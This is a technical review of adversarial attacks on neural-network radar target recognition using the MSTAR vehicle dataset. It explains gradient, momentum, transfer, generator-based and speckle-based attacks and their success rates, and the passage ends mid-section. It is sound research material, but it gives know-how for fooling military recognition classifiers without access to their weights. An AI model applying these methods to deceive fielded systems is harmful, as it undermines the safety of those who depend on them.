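# Adversarial attacks on SAR target recognition without access to the model: transfer, universal perturbations and limited queries

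## SAR target recognition and the attacker who cannot see the model

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces detailed images of the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite. It illuminates the ground with its own microwaves, so it works at night and through cloud and smoke. In automatic target recognition (ATR), a computer names the object in such an image, for example the type of tank or truck. Neural networks now give the best results at this task. As with networks that classify photographs, however, someone who knows a network's weights can compute a faint change to an image that makes the network name the wrong class.

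The operator of a military recognition system has strong reason to keep its weights secret, so researchers have studied what an attacker can do without them. The attacker might use a different network to compute the change to an image, add one fixed pattern to every image, or submit test images and observe the system's outputs. Most of the experiments use MSTAR, a small public set of 1990s radar images of military vehicles.

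### What a SAR image of a vehicle contains

A SAR system sends out microwave pulses as it moves and records the echoes from successive points along its path. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) explain in *SAIPAS* that it then combines the signals in phase. Together, the signals act like those from an antenna as long as that stretch of the path, hence the name "synthetic aperture".

The radar's resolution along the line of sight is roughly $c/2B$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $B$ is the bandwidth of the pulse. Resolution across the line of sight depends on the span of angles over which the radar collects echoes. For MSTAR, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, give a bandwidth of 0.59 GHz around a centre frequency of 9.6 GHz and an angular span of 0.051 radians, or about three degrees. These values give a resolution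 of about 25 centimetres along the line of sight and 31 across it, close to the dataset's stated resolution of one foot. To form the image, a computer places the recorded samples on a rectangular grid of frequencies, applies an inverse Fourier transform and keeps the magnitude. Each pixel then holds the strength of the echo from one small patch of the scene.

A vehicle in such an image looks little like a vehicle in a photograph. At these frequencies the echo from a metal object is close to a sum of echoes from separate parts of it, called scattering centres:

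$$E(f,\phi)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}E_i(f,\phi;\theta_i)$$

Here $f$ is frequency, $\phi$ is the viewing angle, and $\theta_i$ contains the amplitude, position, length and orientation of scattering centre $i$. Three plates meeting at a corner return a compact bright point, while a two-plate corner or a cylinder can return a streak several pixels long. If the vehicle turns a few degrees, other plates and corners face the radar, so the pattern of bright points changes.

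The vehicle blocks the radar pulses and casts a shadow on its far side, with an outline that depends on the vehicle's height and shape. Peng and colleagues note that the vehicle and its shadow carry most of the structural information. The rest of the frame is clutter, meaning echoes from grass, soil or road. A grainy texture called speckle covers the whole image. It arises because the ground within one pixel holds many small reflectors, whose echoes reinforce or cancel one another depending on their exact distances from the radar. Two neighbouring pixels of the same field can therefore differ sharply in brightness.

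### The classifier and the MSTAR benchmark

An ATR classifier usually receives a small cropped image with one vehicle at its centre. It scores each class and reports the one with the highest score. Researchers often use networks designed for photographs, since a single-channel radar image can go into them as a greyscale picture. They have also built small networks for radar, such as AConvNet, which has about 300,000 parameters, compared with about 129 million for the general-purpose VGG11. In tests by Peng and colleagues, both networks classified 98.1% of the MSTAR test images correctly.

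The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) programme. Sandia National Laboratory's radar took the images, which measure 128 by 128 pixels. They show each vehicle from all sides, in steps of about one degree, and at several depression angles (the angle of the radar's line of sight below the horizontal). The standard set-up has ten classes, with training images taken at 17° and test images at 15°.

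| Class | Type of vehicle | Training images (17°) | Test images (15°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | Self-propelled howitzer | 299 | 274 |
| BMP2 | Infantry fighting vehicle | 233 | 195 |
| BRDM2 | Armoured reconnaissance vehicle | 298 | 274 |
| BTR60 | Armoured personnel carrier | 256 | 195 |
| BTR70 | Armoured personnel carrier | 233 | 196 |
| D7 | Bulldozer | 299 | 274 |
| T62 | Tank | 299 | 273 |
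| T72 | Tank | 232 | 196 |
| ZIL131 | Truck | 299 | 274 |
| ZSU234 | Air defence gun | 299 | 274 |
| Total | | 2,747 | 2,425 |

Some authors, including Du and colleagues (2023) in *TAN*, count 2,426 test images. The six networks in *TAN* scored between 96.17% and 98.72%, and the eight networks of Peng and colleagues scored between 96.3% and 98.1%. Such figures are normal for MSTAR, but they overstate the networks' ability, because each class in this set-up is a single physical vehicle that appears in both the training and the test images. The dataset is still a standard choice, and *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026), for example, uses it as a popular test of robustness.

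### Adversarial examples and how to compute them

Let $x$ be an image with true class $y$, and let $f_k(x)$ be the score that a classifier gives to class $k$. An adversarial example is an image $x+\delta$ for which

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

The second condition is the perturbation budget, which limits how much the attacker may change the image. Some studies let no pixel change by more than $\epsilon$, and a common choice in SAR work is 16/255, about 6% of the range from black to white. Others limit the overall size of the change (the $L_2$ norm) or the number of changed pixels (the $L_0$ norm). An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it predict one particular wrong class.

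Budgets of this kind come from work on photographs, where the aim was to make changes that a person would not notice. That aim applies only partly to radar. Lemeire and colleagues point out that people already find SAR images hard to read, so visual subtlety matters less. In SAR studies, the budget is perhaps best understood as a common measure of attack strength.

The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses the loss $L$, the quantity that training tries to make small, which grows as the network gives the true class less probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for every pixel, whether making that pixel brighter would raise or lower the loss. FGSM moves each pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

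$$x^{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

The step works because thousands of tiny effects add up in the same direction. To a first approximation, the loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients over all pixels. The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel. A common input size for MSTAR networks is 88 by 88, or 7,744 pixels. If every pixel mattered equally, a typical random pattern would move the loss only 1/88 as far as the gradient-sign pattern does, since 88 is the square root of 7,744.

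Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride $\alpha$, computes a new gradient each time, and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the budget:

$$x_{i+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_i),y)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\Pi_\epsilon$ stands for pulling the image back within the budget $\epsilon$. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, used ten steps of $\epsilon/8$. With a budget of 16/255, each step is 2/255, so a pixel that always moved in the same direction would reach the limit after eight steps. When they computed the attack on a ResNet-18 network with full knowledge of its weights, the network misclassified 99.63% of the attacked images. Uniform random noise within the same budget caused no errors on that network.

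Some networks are less robust to noise. In the MSTAR tests of *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* (2022), uniform noise misled the ShuffleNetV2 network on 29.7% of images, even at the weakest noise level tested. An attack's success rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the effect of noise on the same network.

Researchers described adversarial examples for photographs in 2013. Peng and colleagues (2024) date the pioneering SAR work to 2020, and *An Empirical Study* credits Huang and colleagues with showing that SAR target recognition is also vulnerable to them. The early SAR papers mostly applied existing computer vision algorithms to radar images. They found that SAR networks were about as vulnerable as optical ones when the attacker knew the weights, and that the wrong predictions on MSTAR clustered in a few classes.

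Researchers still use the same basic attacks. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested their defence against FGSM, PGD and two attacks designed for SAR. *ARMOR* (2026) defines robustness as the accuracy a network keeps under PGD.

### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD both need the gradient of the network under attack, called the victim. An attacker without that gradient needs a substitute, and its quality depends on what else the attacker has. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a separate network, called a surrogate, computes the perturbation on it, and hopes that the perturbation also fools the victim. The attacker can also send images, called queries, to the victim and learn from its outputs.

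| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| The victim model itself | Compute the gradient directly |
| The victim's training images | Train a surrogate on the same data |
| Related measured images | Train a surrogate on real radar images of other vehicles or from other conditions |
| Simulated images only | Train a surrogate on images computed from 3D vehicle models |
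| Scores from queries | Estimate the gradient from how the scores move when the image changes |
| Labels from queries | Search for the boundary at which the predicted class flips |
| No feedback at all | Fix the perturbation in advance, with no chance to correct it |

The table runs only roughly from the attacker's best position at the top to the worst at the bottom, because access to data and feedback from the victim model are separate matters. In SAR transfer experiments, the attacker usually has all the training images but never receives a reply from the victim. An attacker with no images of the right kind may still be able to send thousands of queries.

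Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, classified 164 published attacks on image classifiers by whether the attacker can send queries, what the reply contains (a label, a few top scores or all scores), how closely the attacker's data match the victim's, and how much data the attacker has. Most of the attacks fell into a few combinations of these conditions. Hardly any work covered an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resemble the victim's, although Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice.

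Authors use "black-box" for nearly everything below the first row of the table. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) describes a black-box attacker as an ordinary user who sees the model's output, either a label or a confidence score. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the term for an attacker with minimal knowledge or none, who may have query access but knows nothing else about how the model was trained. NIST uses an intermediate category, "gray-box", for an attacker who has data distributed like the training set.

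By that standard, much of the SAR literature is gray-box. Du and colleagues describe their attack as needing no prior knowledge of the victim, yet they trained all their surrogates and victims on the same MSTAR images. In a 2022 study, Peng and colleagues used the phrase "highly non-cooperative setting" for transfer between networks that also shared a training set. *An Empirical Study* is closer to the "fully black-box" setting it describes, since its attacker trains only on simulated images and sends no queries, though the attacker still knows the radar's frequency, resolution and imaging mode.

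These differences change the results. In 2024 experiments by Peng and colleagues, training the surrogate on simulated images instead of measured ones cut the success of a standard transfer attack by about half. The surrogate's training data is therefore the first thing to check when a SAR paper describes an attack as "black-box".

Peng and colleagues argue in the same study that a military operator would not expose its model through a cloud service, and that an attacker would normally lack the victim's measured images. On this view, experiments that assume either kind of access can mislead. The argument describes the typical attacker persuasively, but the stronger assumptions are still useful. NIST notes that testers use white-box attacks to learn how a system holds up against the worst case. A defender who wants an upper limit on the danger therefore has good reason to begin at the top of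 the table, while someone who wants to know what an outsider could do needs evidence from further down.

### How studies count success

Studies that assume the same kind of attacker may still measure its success differently. Peng and colleagues (2024) divide the number of misclassified images by the total number attacked. Peng and colleagues (2022) and *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* instead use 1,000 test images, 100 from each class, that all eight of their networks classify correctly before the attack. Du and colleagues report the accuracy that remains after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

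The conversion is simple. Let $A$ be the accuracy on clean images and $R$ the accuracy on attacked images, both over the whole test set. The error rate over all images is $1-R$. Among the images that the network first classified correctly, the success rate is

$$S = 1-\frac{R}{A},$$

provided the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

Du and colleagues computed untargeted perturbations on a DenseNet121 surrogate, and the most resistant of the other networks still classified 12.90% of the attacked images correctly (313 of 2,426). The clean accuracies of the possible victim networks ranged from 96.17% to 98.06%, so the converted figures fall within a narrow range.

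| Way of stating the result | Value |
|---|---|
| Accuracy that remains | 12.90% |
| Errors as a share of all images | 87.10% |
| Errors as a share of images first classified correctly | 86.6% to 86.8% |
| Fall in accuracy | 83.3 to 85.2 percentage points |

The third figure could be as high as 90.6% if the attack happened to correct all of the victim model's original mistakes, but an attack that pushes images away from their true class should rarely correct them.

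The choice between the two error rates therefore hardly matters for a strong attack on an accurate network, but it matters more when the attack is weak. A network with a clean accuracy of 96.17% misclassifies 3.83% of images without any attack, and a study that divides by all images would count these errors as successful attacks. If an attack lowered that network's accuracy to 90%, the error rate would be 10% over all images but 6.4% over those first classified correctly.

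The choice of test images also affects the results, though less visibly. Images that all eight networks classify correctly are probably easy ones, so they may be harder to attack than the rest. Using equal numbers of images per class also changes the average, because some classes are far easier to attack than others. One of the universal perturbations in *An Empirical Study* fooled AConvNet on 38.3% of the balanced 1,000 images. Weighting the class results by their shares of the full MSTAR test set raises the figure to 40.2%.

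Targeted attacks need a different baseline. Du and colleagues use each of the ten classes in turn as the target and average over all images, including those already in the target class, so unaltered images score about 10%. Their lowest transfer result was 47.78%. If every image already in the target class counted as a success, the rate on the remaining images would be about 42%.

Finally, a success rate depends on the perturbation budget, and no formula can convert a rate measured under one kind of budget into a rate under another. Du and colleagues limit the $L_2$ norm, which stayed below 3.7 on average in their untargeted attacks. If that figure refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, it corresponds to a typical change of about 7/255 per pixel over a 128 by 128 image. However, their perturbations concentrate on the vehicle, so some pixels may change by much more than the 16/255 that other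 studies allow, while most of the background barely changes. Determining which attack is stronger would require running both on the same networks with the same limit.

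## Theory: why a perturbation made for one network can fool another

FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of one network, but the resulting perturbations often fool other networks too. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured how often this happens on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They split 50,000 training images into five non-overlapping groups and trained a neural network on each. At least 49% of the adversarial examples made for one network also fooled another. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the figure was above 94%.

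These attacks could change each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white, almost five times the usual limit for SAR attacks. Transfer also varied widely between different kinds of classifier. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made for logistic regression, while in the least successful pairing a neural network misclassified only 0.82%.

### Aligned gradients

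A linear example shows what transfer depends on. Let the victim's margin be its score for the true class minus its score for the strongest rival class, so that the victim errs once the margin falls below zero. Let $g_v$ be the gradient of this margin with respect to the image, and $g_s$ the same gradient for the surrogate. The attacker can compute only $g_s$, and moves the image a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the surrogate's margin fastest. If the victim is linear, its own margin falls by

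$$\epsilon\,\|g_v\|\cos\theta,\qquad \cos\theta=\frac{g_s\cdot g_v}{\|g_s\|\,\|g_v\|}.$$

Suppose the margin is 1 and the victim's gradient $g_v$ has length 2. An attacker who follows $g_v$ needs a perturbation of length 0.5. An attacker who instead follows a surrogate's gradient, which has a cosine of 0.3 with $g_v$, needs a length of $1/(2\times0.3)$, or about 1.67.

| Direction of the perturbation | Cosine with the victim's gradient | Length needed |
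|---|---|---|
| Victim's own gradient | 1 | 0.5 |
| Well-aligned surrogate | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Weakly aligned surrogate | 0.3 | 1.67 |
| Typical random direction, 88 by 88 image | about 0.011 | about 44 |

A cosine of 0.3 is 26 times the typical magnitude for a random direction, and half of all random directions raise the margin instead of lowering it.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived this relation for the loss in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* The cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that remains after transfer. The result is exact for linear classifiers but approximate for neural networks, whose gradients change from one image to the next. To test it, they trained surrogates and victims on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten eights and nines. Attacks transferred better between surrogates and victims with better-aligned gradients, relative to a white-box attack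 on the same victim.

The other factor in the formula, the length of $g_v$, depends only on the victim. A victim with steep gradients is easier to fool with a perturbation made on any surrogate, so a high transfer rate may reflect a fragile victim more than a good surrogate. To tell the two apart, a study needs to report the white-box result on the same victim.

### Shared features

Alignment does not explain why two separately trained networks should have similar gradients in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, locate the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker may make:

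$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

Ordinary training rewards a network for using features that improve its accuracy, and many of these features are not robust. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They perturbed each training image until a network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, nearly the whole training set now looked mislabelled. A new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the new labels were random, and 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label. Guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must therefore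 have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary images.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five types of network on the second of these datasets. The types that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network. This supports the shared-feature explanation, though five types are a small sample and other causes remain possible. The paper also cites adversarial examples by the researcher Preetum Nakkiran that neither exploit such features nor transfer. Its theorems about fragile features cover only two classes with Gaussian distributions, so the claim that shared features cause transfer between real networks remains a well-supported conjecture.

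### Nearby decision boundaries

Transfer can also be described geometrically. A decision boundary is the set of images at which a classifier's answer changes. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that transfer depends solely on where the two models' boundaries lie relative to the adversarial example. This is true almost by definition. It is harder to establish whether, and why, the boundaries of different models lie close together.

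Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distances on MNIST in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Along the adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary lay 1.64 from the original image on average, and a second network's boundary lay 0.32 from the surrogate's. So a perturbation that goes about 20% further than the surrogate requires would reach both boundaries on average.

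They also counted how many mutually perpendicular directions cause an error. For two fully connected networks, they found about 44 such directions per image on the surrogate, of which about 25 also fooled the victim. For two convolutional networks, the type used in most SAR studies, they found about 15 on the surrogate, of which only about two also fooled the victim. The often-quoted figure of 25 shared dimensions may therefore be a poor guide to SAR classifiers.

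Tramèr and colleagues studied a perturbation that needs no surrogate model. It shifts an image in the direction from the average of its own class to the average of another. They proved that this shift will fool a classifier with non-zero probability if the classifier's internal features roughly preserve the direction and its final layer relies on it enough. In a test on images of the digits 3 and 7, the shift cut a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%. A convolutional network did not meet the theorem's conditions, and its accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 76%. Because the shift is the same for every image of a class, the result may also help explain why universal perturbations can exist.

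They also showed that adversarial examples may not transfer between two accurate models, even when both are easy to fool. They altered two central pixels of each digit so that the product of the two pixel values revealed the class, a clue that a quadratic model can use but a linear model cannot. Neither model's adversarial examples then fooled the other, whereas more than 60% had transferred on the unaltered digits.

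### Smoothness, and fitting one surrogate too closely

The linear example assumed that the victim's gradient stays constant as the image changes. Suppose instead that it can change by up to $\beta$ per unit of distance. A smaller $\beta$ means a smoother model. The margin is then certain to fall by at least

$$\epsilon\,\|g_v\|\cos\theta-\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\epsilon^2 .$$

Curvature matters much more for a transfer attack because its perturbation has to be longer. With $\beta=0.18$ and the earlier numbers, the length that guarantees an error rises only from 0.5 to 0.51 along the victim's own gradient, but from 1.67 to 3.33 along the surrogate's. If $\beta$ is any larger, no length guarantees success at a cosine of 0.3, though the attack may still work.

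*TRS* (2021) proves a general lower bound on transfer that is higher when the models are smoother and their gradients are better aligned. The bound depends on the smallest cosine between the two models' gradients over all possible inputs, and for real networks that cosine may be too low for the bound to be useful. The paper also shows that perpendicular gradients alone do not prevent transfer, because the models' decision boundaries can still be very close together. If both models are also smooth, transfer must be low.

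Smoothness also matters in the surrogate, because the loss of a rough surrogate has many small peaks that depend on the details of its training. PGD can climb one of these peaks and produce an image that fools the surrogate but no other network. In experiments by Demontis and colleagues, simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates gave better transfer on average, even with only a fifth of the surrogate training data.

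Averaging the gradients of several surrogates can make a perturbation transfer better than using one. This calculation assumes that each network's gradient is the sum of a part common to all networks and a private part, that all these parts are perpendicular to each other, and that all the gradients are equally long. If the surrogate's and victim's gradients have a cosine of 0.3, the common part makes up 30% of each gradient's squared length. The rest of a perturbation along the surrogate's gradient is wasted on that network's private part. Averaging the gradients of four such surrogates shrinks the private part, which raises the cosine to about 0.44 and cuts the perturbation length needed from 1.67 to about 1.15. No number of surrogates can raise the cosine above 0.55, because the victim's gradient has a private part too.

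Other methods try to avoid narrow peaks in the surrogate's loss by looking for adversarial examples around which the loss stays high. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical guarantee for one such method in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*. The guarantee rests partly on an assumption about how losses and success rates rank across models. They support this assumption with attacks from one surrogate on seven victims.

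Making the surrogate smoother does not always improve transfer. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images so that it resists attack. Larger training perturbations made the surrogates smoother but also made their gradients less like those of ordinary networks, so transfer rose at first and then fell. They suggest that the perturbed images shift the training data away from the data used to train ordinary networks, but this remains a hypothesis.

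### Adversarially trained surrogates

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested adversarially trained surrogates on a larger scale, but with no radar images. They used optical photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes. From 36 architectures, each with a normal and an adversarially trained version, they chose four small ones as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, using both versions of each. They used each surrogate to perturb 2,000 images with a budget of 16/255.

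The table gives the victims' average accuracy after the attack. The success rates come from the earlier conversion, $1-R/A$, using average clean accuracies of 78.3% for the normal victims and 64.3% for the adversarially trained ones.

| Surrogate | Victim | Accuracy that remains | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 32.88% | 58% |
| Adversarially trained | Normal | 26.58% | 66% |
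| Normal | Adversarially trained | 48.09% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 80% |

The gain is modest against normal victims but very large against adversarially trained ones. A defender who tests an adversarially trained network only with perturbations from normal surrogates could badly overestimate its resistance.

Adversarially trained surrogates generally produced stronger attacks, but there were exceptions within families of similar networks. Attacks made on a normal DenseNet121 reduced a normal DenseNet201's accuracy to 8.45%, while attacks made on an adversarially trained DenseNet121 reduced it to 11.95%. This fits the alignment explanation, since closely related networks probably have similar gradients already. Awad and colleagues attribute the general effect to adversarially trained networks relying on whole parts of objects, which many networks recognise,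 and less on fine texture. Their evidence for this explanation is a visual comparison of a few networks, which is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself.

The adversarial training was also mild, with a budget of only 2/255, so the experiment does not contradict the finding that strong adversarial training makes surrogates worse. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, had already found the same rise and fall on CIFAR-10. A little robustness in the surrogate helped untargeted attacks slightly and targeted attacks greatly.

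### Why targeted attacks should transfer less well

With ten classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if any of the nine wrong classes overtakes the true one, while a targeted attack needs its chosen class to beat all nine others. The boundary with the target class may also be much further away than the nearest boundary. If the victim's margin over the target class were 3 instead of 1, every length in the linear example would triple. A white-box attacker can correct the direction after each step, but a transfer attacker cannot see when the victim's output has drifted towards some other wrong class.

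Early experiments on large image datasets fit this reasoning. According to the review *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a 2017 study by Liu and colleagues found that untargeted examples transferred easily, while targeted ones rarely produced the chosen class on another network. The difference disappears when there are only two classes, according to the same review.

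### Predictions for SAR

These explanations lead to several predictions about radar images. None of them follows from a theorem, but experiments can test them.

Transfer should be strongest when attacker and victim train on the same images, and weaker when the attacker's images show other vehicles or come from another radar or a simulator. The cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients should fall along with the success rate, and researchers have measured such similarities on SAMPLE, a dataset of paired real and simulated SAR images. The transfer between networks trained on separate MNIST images does not contradict this prediction, because those images came from the same source. Dividing the MSTAR training images between attacker and victim would be an even weaker test, because the views are only about a degree apart and both halves would show the same vehicles from nearly the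 same angles.

Targeted attacks should look better on MSTAR than on ImageNet because MSTAR has fewer classes. If a perturbation sent images to a random wrong class, it would hit the chosen one 11% of the time with MSTAR's ten classes, but only 0.1% of the time with ImageNet's 1,000. Since wrong predictions on MSTAR cluster in a few classes, success should also depend heavily on which class the attacker chooses, which an average over all targets could hide.

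Finally, networks may share features that have nothing to do with the vehicle. If the ground around one class of vehicle differs consistently from the ground around another, all networks trained on those images can learn the difference. A perturbation confined to the background should then transfer well between these networks, but poorly to a victim network trained on images of the same vehicles on different ground. Shared vehicle features and shared backgrounds would both produce a high transfer rate between MSTAR networks, so we cannot tell from the rate alone which is responsible.

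## Experiments where attacker and victim train on the same images

In most SAR transfer experiments, researchers train several networks on the MSTAR training images, use one network's weights to perturb the test images, and then run the other networks on the perturbed images. The networks differ in architecture and in the random details of training, but all learn the same ten vehicles from the same images. These experiments therefore measure how well an attack works when the attacker lacks the victim's architecture and weights but has nearly everything else, including the training images.

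### How to read a surrogate-by-victim matrix

The results usually fill a square table, with a row for each surrogate and a column for each victim. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Attack Algorithm for SAR-ATR Deep Neural Networks Based on MI-FGSM*, tested ten networks in this way. One of their attacks was the standard momentum attack, which works like PGD except that each step follows a running total of past gradients:

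$$g_{t+1}=\mu g_t+\frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old total carries over. Directions that recur from step to step build up and those that keep reversing cancel out, so the attack is less likely to stop at a narrow peak in the surrogate's loss.

The table gives the momentum attack's success rates for five of the ten networks. The budget was 0.06 per pixel, about 15/255, and each figure is a percentage of the images that the victim classified correctly before the attack.

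| Surrogate | VGG16 | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 | A-ConvNet | PVTv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 100 | 56.0 | 40.0 | 55.0 | 26.0 |
| ResNet50 | 12.0 | 100 | 21.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| InceptionV3 | 31.4 | 38.0 | 100 | 65.0 | 12.0 |
| A-ConvNet | 15.5 | 20.9 | 11.5 | 100 | 21.9 |
| PVTv2 | 7.3 | 12.0 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 100 |

The diagonal contains the white-box attacks. Each row shows how useful a network is as a surrogate, and each column shows how easily perturbations from other networks fool it. VGG16 was the best surrogate, with an average success of 45.6% against the other nine networks. It was also the most resistant victim, at 14.2%.

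The fooling rates in the table are far from symmetric. Perturbations made on VGG16 fooled ResNet50 56.0% of the time, but those made on ResNet50 fooled VGG16 only 12.0% of the time. Gradient alignment on the original images cannot explain this difference, because the cosine between two networks' gradients on an image is the same whichever network is the surrogate. The victim's margin, the length of its gradient and the smoothness of the surrogate probably matter too.

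The momentum attack succeeded 21.9% of the time on average over all 90 pairs of different networks, but its success rate on individual pairs ranged from 5.0% to 65.5%. A study with only one surrogate could have obtained a very different result with another.

### TAN: a generator trained against an attenuator

Du and colleagues built their Transferable Adversarial Network (TAN) from two neural networks that each alter an image. The generator $G$ turns a clean image $x$ into an adversarial image $G(x)$ in a single pass. The attenuator $A$ learns to change adversarial images so that the surrogate recognises the vehicle again. Du and colleagues reason that a perturbation that still works after these changes should also work on a different network.

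Let $p_y$ be the probability that the surrogate gives to the true class. For an untargeted attack, the generator minimises

$$L_G=-\tfrac14\log\big(1-p_y(G(x))\big)-\tfrac14\log\big(1-p_y(A(G(x)))\big)+\tfrac12\|G(x)-x\|_2 .$$

The first term rewards the generator for fooling the surrogate, the second for fooling it after the attenuator has altered the image, and the third for keeping the perturbation small. When the surrogate's probability for the true class falls from 99% to 1%, the magnitude of the logarithm in each of the first two terms falls from 4.6 to 0.01. For a targeted attack, the logarithms contain the probability of the chosen class instead.

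The attenuator minimises

$$L_A=-\tfrac14\log p_y(A(x))-\tfrac14\log p_y(A(G(x)))+\tfrac12\|A(x)-x\|_2 .$$

The first term of the attenuator's loss keeps clean images recognisable, because an attenuator that ruined every image would be useless for training the generator. The second term pulls adversarial images back to their true class, which opposes the second term of the generator's loss. The third limits how much the attenuator may change a clean image.

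The two networks train in turn, with three generator updates for each attenuator update, so that the attenuator does not become too strong for the generator to learn. By the end of training, the surrogates classified 2.7% of the adversarial images correctly on average. The attenuator raised this to 28.2%, and the surrogates still recognised 86.1% of the clean images after it had altered them.

Du and colleagues compared TAN with six standard attacks, using each of six networks in turn as the surrogate. All six attacks are iterative variants of FGSM that use momentum, look-ahead steps, random changes to the input, or gradients averaged over nearby images. The table shows the accuracy under attack of the most resistant of the other five networks, so lower figures mean better transfer.

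| Surrogate | TAN | Best of six standard attacks | Worst of six standard attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 12.90% | 23.54% | 36.11% |
| GoogLeNet | 26.88% | 33.22% | 44.44% |
| InceptionV3 | 23.45% | 37.18% | 56.06% |
| MobileNet | 18.59% | 53.34% | 65.99% |
| ResNet50 | 12.94% | 22.67% | 33.84% |
| ShuffleNet | 23.54% | 56.68% | 70.03% |

The discussion in *TAN* compares its method with the worst of the standard attacks. It also misquotes two figures from the full results, giving 11.01% instead of 12.94% for ResNet50 and 68.51% instead of 70.03% for ShuffleNet. The best standard attack is a fairer comparison, and TAN beats it by 6 to 35 percentage points. Across all 30 pairs of different networks, victim accuracy averaged 14.0% under TAN and 31.2% under the best standard attack.

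The advantage was larger in the targeted tests, where higher figures mean better transfer. This table shows the lowest success rate among the five victims.

| Surrogate | TAN | Best of six standard attacks | Worst of six standard attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 52.39% | 37.62% | 22.18% |
| GoogLeNet | 55.02% | 29.75% | 19.63% |
| InceptionV3 | 54.57% | 29.51% | 19.49% |
| MobileNet | 57.66% | 21.92% | 15.52% |
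| ResNet50 | 66.26% | 34.25% | 19.36% |
| ShuffleNet | 47.78% | 20.36% | 13.06% |

Unaltered images score 10% on this measure, so the weakest standard attacks had almost no effect, but TAN made the victim model assign at least about half of the images to the chosen class.

TAN's perturbations had an average $L_2$ norm of 3.4 in the untargeted tests, slightly below that of most of the other attacks, so a larger perturbation does not explain its lead. Once trained, the generator was also faster, taking about 2 milliseconds per image compared with 4 to 109 for the standard attacks.

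The cause of the improvement is less certain. Du and colleagues credit the contest between the generator and the attenuator, but they report no results for a generator trained without an attenuator. The generator learns from thousands of images, whereas the standard attacks treat each image separately, and this difference alone might lead it to patterns that many networks share. Du and colleagues also tuned the method's settings through "numerous experiments" and do not say whether they used results on the victims to choose them. If so, the attack benefited indirectly from feedback that the assumed attacker would not have.

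### Changing the speckle

Some attacks use speckle, the grainy pattern in radar images. Speckle differs between images even when the vehicle and viewing angle are nearly the same, so a perturbation that depends on the exact speckle in one image may transfer poorly. Peng and colleagues' 2022 speckle-variant attack therefore reconstructs the speckle pattern while computing the perturbation. It also extracts the region around the target.

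Wan and colleagues combined a similar idea with an improved form of momentum. At each step, with probability one half, their attack smooths the image with a Lee filter, a standard speckle-reduction tool, and multiplies the result by fresh random speckle, so that the gradient comes from a slightly different version of the image each time. The attack also computes the gradient one step ahead, adapts its step size and blends the new gradient with the running total. Averaged over the 90 pairs, its success rate was 38.1%, compared with 21.9% for the standard momentum attack.

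They also added the parts one at a time, using nine networks together as the surrogate and the tenth as the victim. These are the averages over the ten possible victims.

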